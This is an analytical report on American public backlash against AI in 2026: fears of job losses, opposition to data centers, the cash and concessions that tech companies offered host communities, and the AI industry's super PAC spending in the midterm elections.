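Layoff announcements must have contributed too. Technology companies had cut more than 96,000 jobs in 2026 by June, The Next Web reported, and several executives attributed cuts to AI. But the wider job market had not collapsed. Employers added 178,000 jobs in March, and unemployment was 4.3%. In a study of 6,000 executives that Angelo cited, the vast majority had seen little effect from AI on their operations. Quinnipiac's respondents seem to have recognized this, since only 30% of those with jobs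 worried that AI would make their own work obsolete. Most people were describing job losses they had heard were coming, often from the people building AI, rather than losses they had experienced.

AI companies frighten their own customers when they forecast mass job losses, but they also tell investors and corporate buyers how powerful their products are. Axios quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who said the warnings were "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego." Altman called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing." The warnings may also be sincere, and an executive who expects mass unemployment would not help the public by hiding it.

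Both men later softened their forecasts. In May Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear, according to TechRadar's *I'm delighted to be wrong about this*. Amodei suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and get far more done. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Call us whatever the hell you want* that both men's companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public.

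Such reassurance may not work. In a Blue Rose survey of 2,716 people on March 10, 67% distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who said AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 26% trusted them. A company that has predicted an upheaval for a year can't easily convince people that it has changed its mind, especially when it wants them to buy its shares.

### Costs people can see

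The industry's forecasts explain the fear for jobs better than the opposition to data centers. Opponents of data centers most often cite practical reasons. When Quinnipiac gave them a list of three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list didn't include AI itself, so the poll doesn't measure how many people opposed data centers because of AI.

Bove cited a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in neighborhoods with data centers, but wrote that storms and utilities' other spending had probably raised prices more in most of the country. People can see their bills go up, but they learn from news and politicians that a data center may be the cause. According to Osmonbekov, Pew found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought the centers were mostly bad for household energy costs.

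Worry about energy may also matter less than people say. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of those worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of those who weren't worried. The gap was much larger for concern about the environment, where 78% of those who were worried opposed one, compared with 52% of the rest.

People also dislike the way officials approve data centers. In ARI's July poll, *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 77% of voters were concerned about deals made without public input, the same share as were concerned about higher electricity bills. The companies could address that complaint by giving up secrecy and asking residents earlier, without changing the data centers themselves.

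### Advertising and public relations

Most companies began with advertising. Bove reported that in late 2025 Meta spent more than $6 million to run folksy advertisements in eight states and Washington, D.C., about what data centers do for local economies. By June 2026, Nvidia, Amazon and Google were publicizing plans to use much less water.

On July 23, 2026, Meta started a broader campaign with a video of concerts, snowboarding and laughing children. The narrator recalled how Facebook had reconnected people with friends, and promised that Meta's intentions would never change. "Call us optimists, call us dreamers, call us whatever the hell you want," he said, "but we're betting on people," according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026).

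The video avoided what worried people. Mara Einstein, who teaches media studies at Queens College in New York, told Osmonbekov that Meta was "not really responding to what the fundamental issue is," namely how AI would affect the viewer. Meta had recently cut 8,000 jobs, and employees had sued it the week before, alleging that it used AI to help choose whom to dismiss. Reminding viewers of Facebook's early years was also risky if Lehane was right that anger at social media was part of the problem. Anthropic's World Cup advertisement, by contrast, addressed fears of AI directly.

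Zuckerberg followed the video with a manifesto in August, arguing that the greatest risk from AI was one entity having too much control over it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he also promised money to communities that host Meta's data centers. Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the manifesto was "replete with inconsistencies" between Zuckerberg's words and what he and other technology leaders kept doing (Austin, in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*).

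None of these companies appears to have published evidence that its advertising changed anyone's mind. Support for local data centers fell from 21% to 14% between Annenberg's two surveys, both conducted after Meta's first campaign began. But those advertisements ran in only a few states, and a national poll can't show what opinion in those states would have been without them. Meta could find out by comparing towns where the advertisements ran with similar towns where they didn't. Annenberg's summer survey ended four days before the July video came out, so it can't measure that campaign's effect.

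## What companies offered the places that host data centers

Companies had advertised to improve people's opinion of data centers, but this gave people nothing in return for living near one. By the autumn of 2026, the largest companies were also offering money.

Companies had usually offered jobs. When Amazon announced a $10 billion expansion in North Carolina, it promised 500 skilled jobs and a $150,000 community fund, equal to $15 for every $1 million of the investment, with grants of up to $10,000. But two days after the midterms, Curi (2026) wrote in *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* that jobs "won't be enough, since they are temporary."

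Politicians who supported data centers were also telling the companies to pay more. In an August memo, Senate Republicans' campaign arm said the industry had to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one." On October 21, Trump urged the companies to pay people and communities a "dividend" if they wanted their data centers to be popular. Some critics were already calling such payments "bribes," according to Levy and Huamani (2026), in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*.

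### Three promises of $1 billion

Amazon announced a program called Built Together on October 2. The company said it would spend more than $1 billion over five years on free community college, skilled trades training and home energy upgrades in counties with its data centers, and that it would publish its energy and water use every year (Capelouto (2026), in *Amazon launches new data center commitments*). The yearly figures could settle some arguments about water if Amazon reports them for each site.

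Amazon's new program is small compared with its capital spending and may not increase what data center communities receive. *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon said it had already spent more than $1 billion in these communities over the previous three years, or about $330 million a year. The new program comes to about $200 million a year, so if it replaces the earlier spending, the communities will get less than before. Levy and Huamani describe the new money as an addition to what Amazon already gives schools, charities and job training, which would make it a real increase. In either case, $200 million is less than a thousandth of the $220 billion that Amazon expected to spend on data centers and other capital projects in 2026.

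Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, presented the offer as part of a national effort. In *The race our nation can’t afford to lose*, Garman (2026) compared data centers to the interstate highways and warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI because of the more than 100 moratoriums under consideration. He also wrote that companies were building "without taxpayer money." The companies do pay for construction, but he left out the sales tax exemptions that most states give data centers.

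Google said its spending on local programs in data center communities would reach $1 billion by the end of 2027. This is a running total, so it may include money already spent. Google also promised to pay full property taxes on the land and buildings of all its new data center campuses, but didn't mention the computers inside, which account for much of a data center's cost. On November 5, Google said it would cover the electricity costs of a $17 billion data center in Wyoming and pay for the related grid upgrades, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026).

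Meta promised host communities $1 billion "in the coming years," in Levy and Huamani's words, which makes its annual value impossible to work out.

Microsoft started earlier and emphasized cash less. In January it said it would ask utilities and regulators to charge its AI data centers enough to cover new power plants, lines and grid upgrades, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). This was part of a five-point plan called Community-First AI Infrastructure. Microsoft also has a Datacenter Community Pledge, which Curi lists beside Amazon's fund but without a dollar amount. It has also turned down a couple of local tax breaks. In February, Anthropic made a commitment on electricity costs, which Deutscher compares to Google's in Wyoming.

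### OpenAI's compact and blueprint

OpenAI published two documents on November 5, two days after the election. The National Community Compact contains promises about OpenAI's own data centers. In the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, the company asks lawmakers to turn some of those promises into rules for the whole industry. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* that OpenAI said it had been working on the pledges before the vote. That is believable, since the company had already promised in January to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need.

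Under the compact, OpenAI would publish construction plans and noise projections before building starts, and report water and electricity use. It would use less power when grid demand is high, and give financial guarantees to protect other customers if it canceled or delayed a project. Each site would get its own "local compact," with annual updates and a person to answer residents' questions.

*OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI's promise to give residents a say in design applies to future sites that it "owns and operates." Many of the data centers OpenAI uses belong to other companies. In Pike County, Ohio, the developer SB Energy will build, own and operate the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has promised a separate Ohio Community Compact and yearly reports on hiring, water and energy there,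 so residents won't necessarily get less, but they will have to rely on that document rather than the national one.

The blueprint would limit developers' use of nondisclosure agreements and make them cover their electricity costs. It would also create incentives for AI companies that cut their power use when the grid is under stress. OpenAI would benefit from all of these measures, because its competitors would have to match promises it has already made and it could collect incentives for reductions it already plans. The rules might still be good, and they would bind OpenAI too.

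The money for school meals, parks and first responders is separate from the blueprint's proposals. OpenAI has committed $80 million on top of its taxes to Effingham County, Georgia, where it plans a $20 billion data center. This includes $4.8 million for school meals for all 14,000 students in the county, or about $340 each. The grant makes breakfast and lunch free for the 2026–27 school year, according to WSB-TV's *OpenAI $4.8M grant provides student meals for Effingham County families* (2026). The site will receive electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. The free meals will therefore end before the data center opens unless OpenAI renews the grant.

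| Company | Sum | Period | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $1 billion | Five years | College, trades training and home energy upgrades in data center counties |
| Google | $1 billion in total | By the end of 2027 | Local programs in data center communities |
| Meta | $1 billion | "The coming years" | Host communities |
| OpenAI | $80 million | One school year for the meals | Effingham County, Georgia |

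County leaders expected the project to bring much more than the grants, saying it could create up to 1,000 permanent jobs and eliminate the county's property tax on people's main homes (Lannigan, in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*). In August, local agencies promised homeowners tax breaks from part of OpenAI's payments but did not say what they would do with the remaining millions (Lee (2026), in *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall*). Renters, who don't receive a property tax bill, would benefit from the tax breaks only if their landlords passed the savings on.

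OpenAI also offered every college student in Georgia a $100 credit for Codex, its AI programming tool. It valued the offer at $71 million, which assumes that about 710,000 students use the whole credit. The offer probably costs OpenAI less than that, because the company is giving away its own product and may gain paying customers. *OpenAI pledges $71 million for Georgia college students to use AI platform* (Armesto, 2026) reported that more than 100 people from the Savannah area had protested outside the project's open house the week before.

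### "Compute campuses"

OpenAI's documents replace the term "data center" with "compute campus." The company argues the new term better describes the sites' effect on the local economy, since replacing the hardware every few years creates steady demand for skilled workers and suppliers. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Curi the new name was meant to "provoke that conversation." He wanted people to see the projects as "long-term, durable, economically transformative."

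Some policymakers and consumer advocates called the new name a gimmick. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that a company "can't rename your way out of a problem," and compared the change to Facebook renaming itself Meta. He thought a new name worked best after a company had improved its product. He also expected "campus" to mislead people, because it "implies a university, not a warehouse." Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safeguards, said residents would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood that uses a bunch of water."

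The criticism of the name is hard to answer. Developers already called their larger sites data center campuses, so OpenAI mainly dropped the unpopular words "data center". At the same time, it announced changes to how it builds, which is closer to what Adamson recommends, but residents can't yet judge whether those changes are real. Lehane himself wrote after the election that data centers had come to stand for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their future, and a new name does little to address those worries.

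### The $50,000 bonuses in Louisiana

Teachers near Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, received $50,000 bonuses from a 1 percent local sales tax that the school board collects to reward its teachers. Tax receipts soared because thousands of workers and contractors came to build the data center and spent money in the area. Meta (2026) also credited the bonuses to higher tax revenue from its project. Curi expected companies to make more payments like these, although Meta didn't pay the bonuses itself.

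Public records show that the Richland Parish school system had paid $13.76 million in bonuses by November, according to 99.9 KTDY's *Data Center Money Paid $50,935 Bonuses in Richland Parish*. Teachers, principals, counselors and administrators each received $50,935, up from a maximum of $10,200 the year before. The superintendent, whose salary is more than $191,000, received the same amount. Another 124 support staff received $17,472 each.

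The bonus was as large as a year's pay for many teachers. Salaries in the district range from about $29,000 to $52,000, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The superintendent, Sheldon Jones, said that every teacher the district interviewed was fully certified, for the first time in his 30-year career.

The bonuses may not last, because they depend on construction. Local officials expect sales tax receipts to rise for another three to five years, but Scott Franklin, a director at the parish chamber of commerce, warned that their current level "may be somewhat temporary." Many of the businesses that have done well also depend on construction. Meta's examples include a taco restaurant that feeds hundreds of people a day and a bus company that grew from 40 coaches to 102. Meta expects more than 1,000 permanent jobs, which is a lot for a parish of 20,000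 people but far fewer than the 5,000 or more workers at the peak of construction.

Meta's own gifts were much smaller than the bonuses. It had given more than $1 million directly to the parish since December 2024, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Meta has also announced $5 million for scholarships at a community college and more than $1 billion for local roads, water and sewage systems. In 2024, when the project was a $10 billion data center, Meta promised more than $200 million for infrastructure. Both infrastructure sums are about 2 percent of the project's price at the time. Meta would presumably need some of that work to run the site anyway.

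Meta will pay no state or local sales tax on the data center's equipment for 20 years. Fortune cited an estimate that this would save the company about $3.3 billion on $35 billion worth of processors, roughly 240 times what the school system paid in bonuses. The parish would have received only part of that tax, and Meta might have built elsewhere if it had not been offered the exemption. Accounts of the terms differ. Richland Today, a local newspaper, described a 30-year break on sales and property taxes in exchange for an annual payment. Meta paid the parish $22.4 million in May, according to the Journal, as quoted in the Pelican Institute's *For the Children?*.

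If the board had divided the $13.76 million equally among everyone in the parish, each person would have received about $690. Most residents do not work for the schools, so they got no bonus, but they still have to live with the construction. Moneywise's *Some Louisiana teachers are getting $50,000 bonuses* reports that crashes on roads near the site rose by more than 600 percent and that the median house price in the parish rose from about $105,000 in November 2024 to about $295,000 in May 2026. Few houses sell in such a small place, so the true increase may be smaller, but even a much smaller increase would help owners who sell and hurt people who want to buy.

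The project also affects people outside Richland Parish. Friday Ellis, the mayor of nearby Monroe, has heard complaints about housing costs, construction debris and dangerous accidents, but the tax-funded bonuses go only to Richland Parish's school employees. The project may also change electricity bills across Entergy's territory. Meta says its power agreement will save customers more than $2 billion over 20 years, while analysts cited by Senate investigators expected another deal linked to the project to raise bills.

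The school board resisted a July 28 request for the bonus records, and the official who handled the request had received the full bonus herself. The board released the records after an attorney for a press freedom group sent a letter in September. No nondisclosure agreements were involved, but residents still struggled to get basic facts about who was gaining from the data center.

### Making the promises binding

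None of the company-wide funds appears to give a particular town a legal right to the money. Amazon could spend its $1 billion in other counties or stop after two years. Some promises about electricity are firmer because a regulator can enforce them. OpenAI, for example, says that Georgia's utility rules prohibit passing its project's costs on to existing customers.

A community benefit agreement could give a town the same protection for other promises. In this contract, a developer commits to specific benefits, usually in return for a permit or local groups' support. If a developer promises a county $5 million a year for its schools, for example, the agreement can set the payment dates, require the developer to put money aside in advance, bind any later owner of the site, and specify who may sue if a payment doesn't arrive. The county has the most power to insist on such terms before it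 rezones the land.

Deutscher describes OpenAI's local compacts as documents that the company publishes. They could become agreements of this kind if towns signed them as contracts. Representative Rob Bresnahan's bill would push developers to sign such contracts.

Even a good contract protects only the people it names, and the officials or groups who negotiate it may not represent the neighbors who will hear the generators.

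The candidates who won in November wanted more than the companies had offered. According to Curi, many of them had similar demands, and some new state leaders had campaigned for binding agreements. The two sides were fairly close on electricity, at least in principle. The companies had promised to pay for the power and infrastructure they used, but the candidates also wanted them to bring their own supply. In Effingham County, OpenAI is instead buying 3.2 gigawatts from Georgia Power.

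By late October Google also said that it, like Amazon and Microsoft, had stopped requiring officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Meta was reviewing its use of them. OpenAI won't make officials sign one before negotiating, but it may still ask them to protect "proprietary or competitively sensitive information," a phrase that could cover a great deal. Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two possible Google data centers in Minnesota, told Levy and Huamani that she saw more public relations from Google but no more disclosure of critical details.

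The gap between what the winning candidates wanted and what companies offered was wider on taxes, labor and the environment. The candidates wanted to end tax breaks, but Google's promise on taxes covers only land and buildings, and Microsoft's covers only a few places. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants companies to hire licensed union labor. OpenAI offers to tell unions and training providers what jobs are coming, which is useful but doesn't require contractors to hire union members. Amazon promised cleaner backup generators and OpenAI promised independent noise studies, but reporting a site's water use doesn't limit it.

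### Whether the offers changed votes

No new offer has clearly turned a vote in a data center's favor so far. Amazon, Google and Meta had announced their $1 billion plans before the midterms, and voters still approved nearly every local restriction. This is weak evidence against the offers, because few people would have benefited from the money by then and many places on the ballot may not have been due to receive any. The Louisiana bonuses can't have influenced the decision to approve Hyperion, since teachers received them well after construction began.

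Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group against a possible Amazon-backed project in Montour County, Pennsylvania, called Amazon's commitments "propaganda." He thought the company had met more resistance than it expected and was looking for a way to overcome it. Dustin Morris, a farmer in Richland Parish, was more open to the trade and said, "Maybe it's OK for us to grow a data center." He had received an offer for his land near the site.

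Money seems to have persuaded officials more than residents, since officials have budgets to balance. Effingham's leaders were already promising tax cuts while residents protested, and the Festus council kept supporting its data center after half its members lost their seats. But companies can't rely on officials alone, because voters can replace them. Drew Nations, a developer in North Carolina, thought companies should deal with noise, hide the buildings from view and give up property tax breaks. Those changes would address neighbors' complaints, and a council could write all of them into a permit.

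## AI money in the 2026 election campaigns

AI companies offered money to the places that host data centers, and their executives, employees and investors also spent money to influence who would write the country's AI laws. Much of this political money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Two rival networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 campaigns, one favoring light regulation and the other stronger safeguards.

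### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million. It aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network wants a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

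Its founders copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy. In 2024, a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars attacking candidates who wanted strict rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. The attacks were also meant to make politicians who were not on the ballot that year worry that they could be targeted next.

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future and aims to counter it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In February, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the gift on elections, so the money for campaign advertisements had to come from other donors,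 including employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a large gift for lobbying can still help a network's election work by freeing other donors' money for campaigns.

Each network has one arm for each party. Leading the Future supports Republicans through American Mission and Democrats through Think Big. Public First supports Republicans through Defending Our Values and Democrats through Jobs and Democracy. Separate names are useful because the advertisements contradict one another. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA," while in Texas another advertisement called Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior."

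Many of the advertisements hardly mentioned AI. Fortune (2026) reported that before the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups promised to fight the Trump administration and only occasionally referred to their own industries. Voters who saw these messages were not choosing between two approaches to AI, so their votes are weak evidence of which approach they preferred.

Several smaller groups joined in during the year. Leading the Future added a super PAC called Building the Future to support data centers. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, had spent $1.2 million by mid-October opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported. In October, Tomorrow Together, another new group that favors AI safety rules, announced $4 million in spending.

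### How much the industry raised and spent

In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry-backed groups had raised hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous year, but by mid-October the largest network had spent $28.4 million. Both figures can be right, because donors may promise money long before they pay it, and a super PAC may hold money for months or never spend it on a candidate.

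Leading the Future's original $100 million included money that had been pledged but not yet received. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported that Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and other technology leaders had put in $50 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April the network said it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. If that total included everything the Brockmans had promised, $25 million of it never arrived.

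| Stage | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in August 2025 | $100 million | Leading the Future at its launch |
| Announced as raised by April 2026 | More than $140 million | Leading the Future and affiliated groups |
| Given by late September 2026 | More than $180 million | AI companies and major donors, to groups on both sides |
| Spent by mid-October 2026 | $28.4 million | Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs |
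| Spent in the whole election cycle | $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate seats |

The $180 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It includes gifts to nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counts Anthropic among the givers. "Hundreds of millions" fits better if it also covers money outside the two networks. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) reports that AI executives and companies gave $42 million this election cycle to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Including that money brings the total to more than $220 million.

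The tracker run by the writer Molly White shows a larger total, $526.6 million in contributions, but that includes money from the crypto industry. White also warns readers in *Tech Influence Watch* not to add up contributions, money that super PACs hold and money they spend, because these are the same dollars at three stages. If a donor gives $10 million to a super PAC, which then spends it all on advertisements, adding the three figures gives $30 million.

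The $79 million, also from White's tracker, covers spending by both sides. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and perhaps a few million more by election day, so well over half of the total came from other groups. Sledge found that the two main networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Even if all of Leading the Future's $28.4 million had gone to primaries, Public First would have spent at least $22 million on them. Public First had therefore probably outspent Leading the Future, despite its reputation as the underdog.

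Much of Leading the Future's money does not appear in its candidate spending. If the network really raised $140 million, at least $50 million was neither spent on candidate races by mid-October nor included in the cash it reported that month. Some of it presumably paid for staff, research and advertisements about AI policy that named no candidate, or stayed with affiliated groups that disclose less. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. These payments may include some of the candidate spending, so they cannot simply be subtracted from the $50 million.

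Federal totals also leave out spending on state elections. In August, Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs on both sides had spent money on those races. A seat in a state legislature can matter as much as one in Congress to an industry that wants to stop state AI laws.

### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight was in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Representative Jerrold Nadler was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, a State Assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for advanced AI.

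In November 2025, Leading the Future made Bores, a little-known legislator, its first target. He was far from the frontrunner in a crowded field, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Bores could now tell Democratic voters that some of the richest men in Silicon Valley wanted to stop him.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. By either count, the primary accounted for more than a quarter of AI super PAC spending in federal races. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat.

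Leading the Future had defeated Bores, the candidate it most wanted to keep out of Congress, but it had not gained an ally. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). On the main question that divides the two networks, Lasher will probably vote much as Bores would have.

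An advantage of nearly two to one in AI money was not enough to elect a candidate in this race. The final count cannot separate the effects of the two networks' spending, because they worked against each other. Bores started well behind, and he may have finished second because of the publicity, in spite of the advertisements, or for reasons unrelated to AI. He might also have done worse without Public First's money.

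The race may have had more influence on other politicians. Before June, legislators considering sponsoring an AI safety bill had to consider that Leading the Future might spend millions of dollars to end their careers. Afterwards, they also knew that another network might spend even more to defend them. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." He had just lost and had reason to look for a benefit, but the race did get AI regulation far more attention than a House primary normally would.

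### "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive November race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

Other counts are somewhat lower than $4.8 million. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported $4.5 million, based on third-quarter filings, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported nearly $4.1 million. Later spending probably explains some of the difference, since Building the Future alone spent $400,000 in October. The $4.8 million supported Graham in a primary runoff, which she won, as well as in the general election, which she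 lost.

Rouhandeh thought Graham attracted so much money because the industry was desperate to keep allies in an increasingly hostile climate, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI. He wrote that the nickname might have been less damaging two years earlier, when people still saw data centers as a promising source of growth. In 2026 it associated her with something most Americans did not want near their homes, and the super PACs' filings made the association easier to believe.

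Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's money, so her defeat is not clear evidence that the money backfired. Republicans lost Senate seats across the country that night, including some where AI groups had spent very little. In Kansas, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932, Senator Roger Marshall lost with just $81,000 in AI money supporting him. Graham's defeat does show that $4.8 million was not enough to protect a Republican in a bad year for the party, even in a state that usually elects Republicans.

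The two races also tested different things. In New York, the network attacked a Democrat who wanted to regulate AI, and party loyalty could not decide the outcome. In South Carolina, it supported a Republican, and party loyalty and anger at the president affected every vote.

### Second thoughts among the donors

By the autumn, some of Leading the Future's founding donors wanted to distance themselves from it. Brockman and his wife had originally promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). At the end of September it emerged that he had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he called the donations "so much of a distraction." The network kept the first $25 million.

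OpenAI's employees had been objecting for months. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. On June 1, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a blog post about its views on AI policy and politics, but this did not settle the dispute. Many employees were also making their own political donations. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that these donations were more in line with Anthropic's position than with Brockman's.

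Brockman, OpenAI's president, had donated his own money, but the donations were hard to separate from the company. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had helped found Leading the Future, which attacked candidates for wanting stricter rules. By September Brockman was the group's best-known donor, but OpenAI's official position was moving away from the group's. That month Amodei published an essay calling for federal regulation of all the leading American AI companies, and Legum and Crosby reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed it.

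Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, regretted ever giving to Leading the Future, according to Jay Carney, a former press secretary to President Obama who works for Conway. Hashim and Irwin think the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. By late October, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, by Rouhandeh's count. A Democrat like Conway might well object to that split while his party was trying to win back Congress.

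In early October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026) put it more strongly in his headline, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Altman spoke a month before the midterms, so he could not have been judging their results. He also had an interest in distancing OpenAI from a super PAC that had angered his staff. But OpenAI's president had paid for much of this spending, so Altman had little reason to call it a failure unless he believed it.

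Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) argued that even the industry's richest men were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. They were holding back mainly from spending that voters could see and opponents could attack. Dayen cites a Public Citizen count that found the executives who met Trump at the White House in September, together with their families and companies, had given $227 million to his campaign, his super PAC and projects such as the White House ballroom.

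### Safe seats

In July, after the New York primary, Leading the Future still had $31 million available, and the latest filings suggested that its biggest spending might lie ahead, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Less than a week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

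Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." His group campaigns against corporate political spending, but the pattern fits his explanation, because a candidate in a close race has the most to lose from a nickname like Graham's. The withdrawal of Brockman's money may also have made the network more careful, though the network still had just over $20 million unspent at the end of the campaign.

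Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more successful than it is. Suppose a group gives $100,000 to each of nine candidates who are certain to win, and $4 million to a tenth who loses a close race. It can truthfully say that 90 percent of its candidates won, although more than 80 percent of its money went to the loser. Fairshake, the crypto group, described its results in much the same way. Its candidates won 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that they won all 74 races in which they were favored and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

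Money spent on safe seats can still bring influence, because a representative who was going to win anyway will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. This influence is hard to detect in election results. However, Leading the Future didn't always support the candidates its original mission would suggest. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

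### Winners and losers in a Democratic year

According to a Fortune tally cited by Stan, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but it had backed some of the losing Republicans itself.

| Race | Who spent the money | Sum and purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12, Democratic primary | Leading the Future | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
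| New York 12, Democratic primary | Public First | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Won the runoff, lost in November |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Colorado 8 | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
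| Alabama 2 | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Won both |

Republicans lost every November race in the table except Nebraska's. Public First's spending looks effective in Colorado because it opposed a Republican there, and ineffective in Alabama because it supported one. Evans, the Colorado Republican, was also an unlikely target for anger about data centers, since he had led the House bill on their electricity costs. A super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen also spent $977,000 to help Evans's Democratic opponent, Manny Rutinel, win his primary.

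The crypto industry also did badly in the midterms, despite spending about $170 million, more than twice as much as the AI groups. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that several of the industry's best-known picks lost. The industry spent more than $64 million to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate, but he won. Crypto had provoked far less anger than data centers had, so its losses suggest that the swing to the Democrats would have hurt the AI groups even if AI had been popular. The comparison is imperfect because Brown's opponent, Jon Husted, was also in trouble over data centers.

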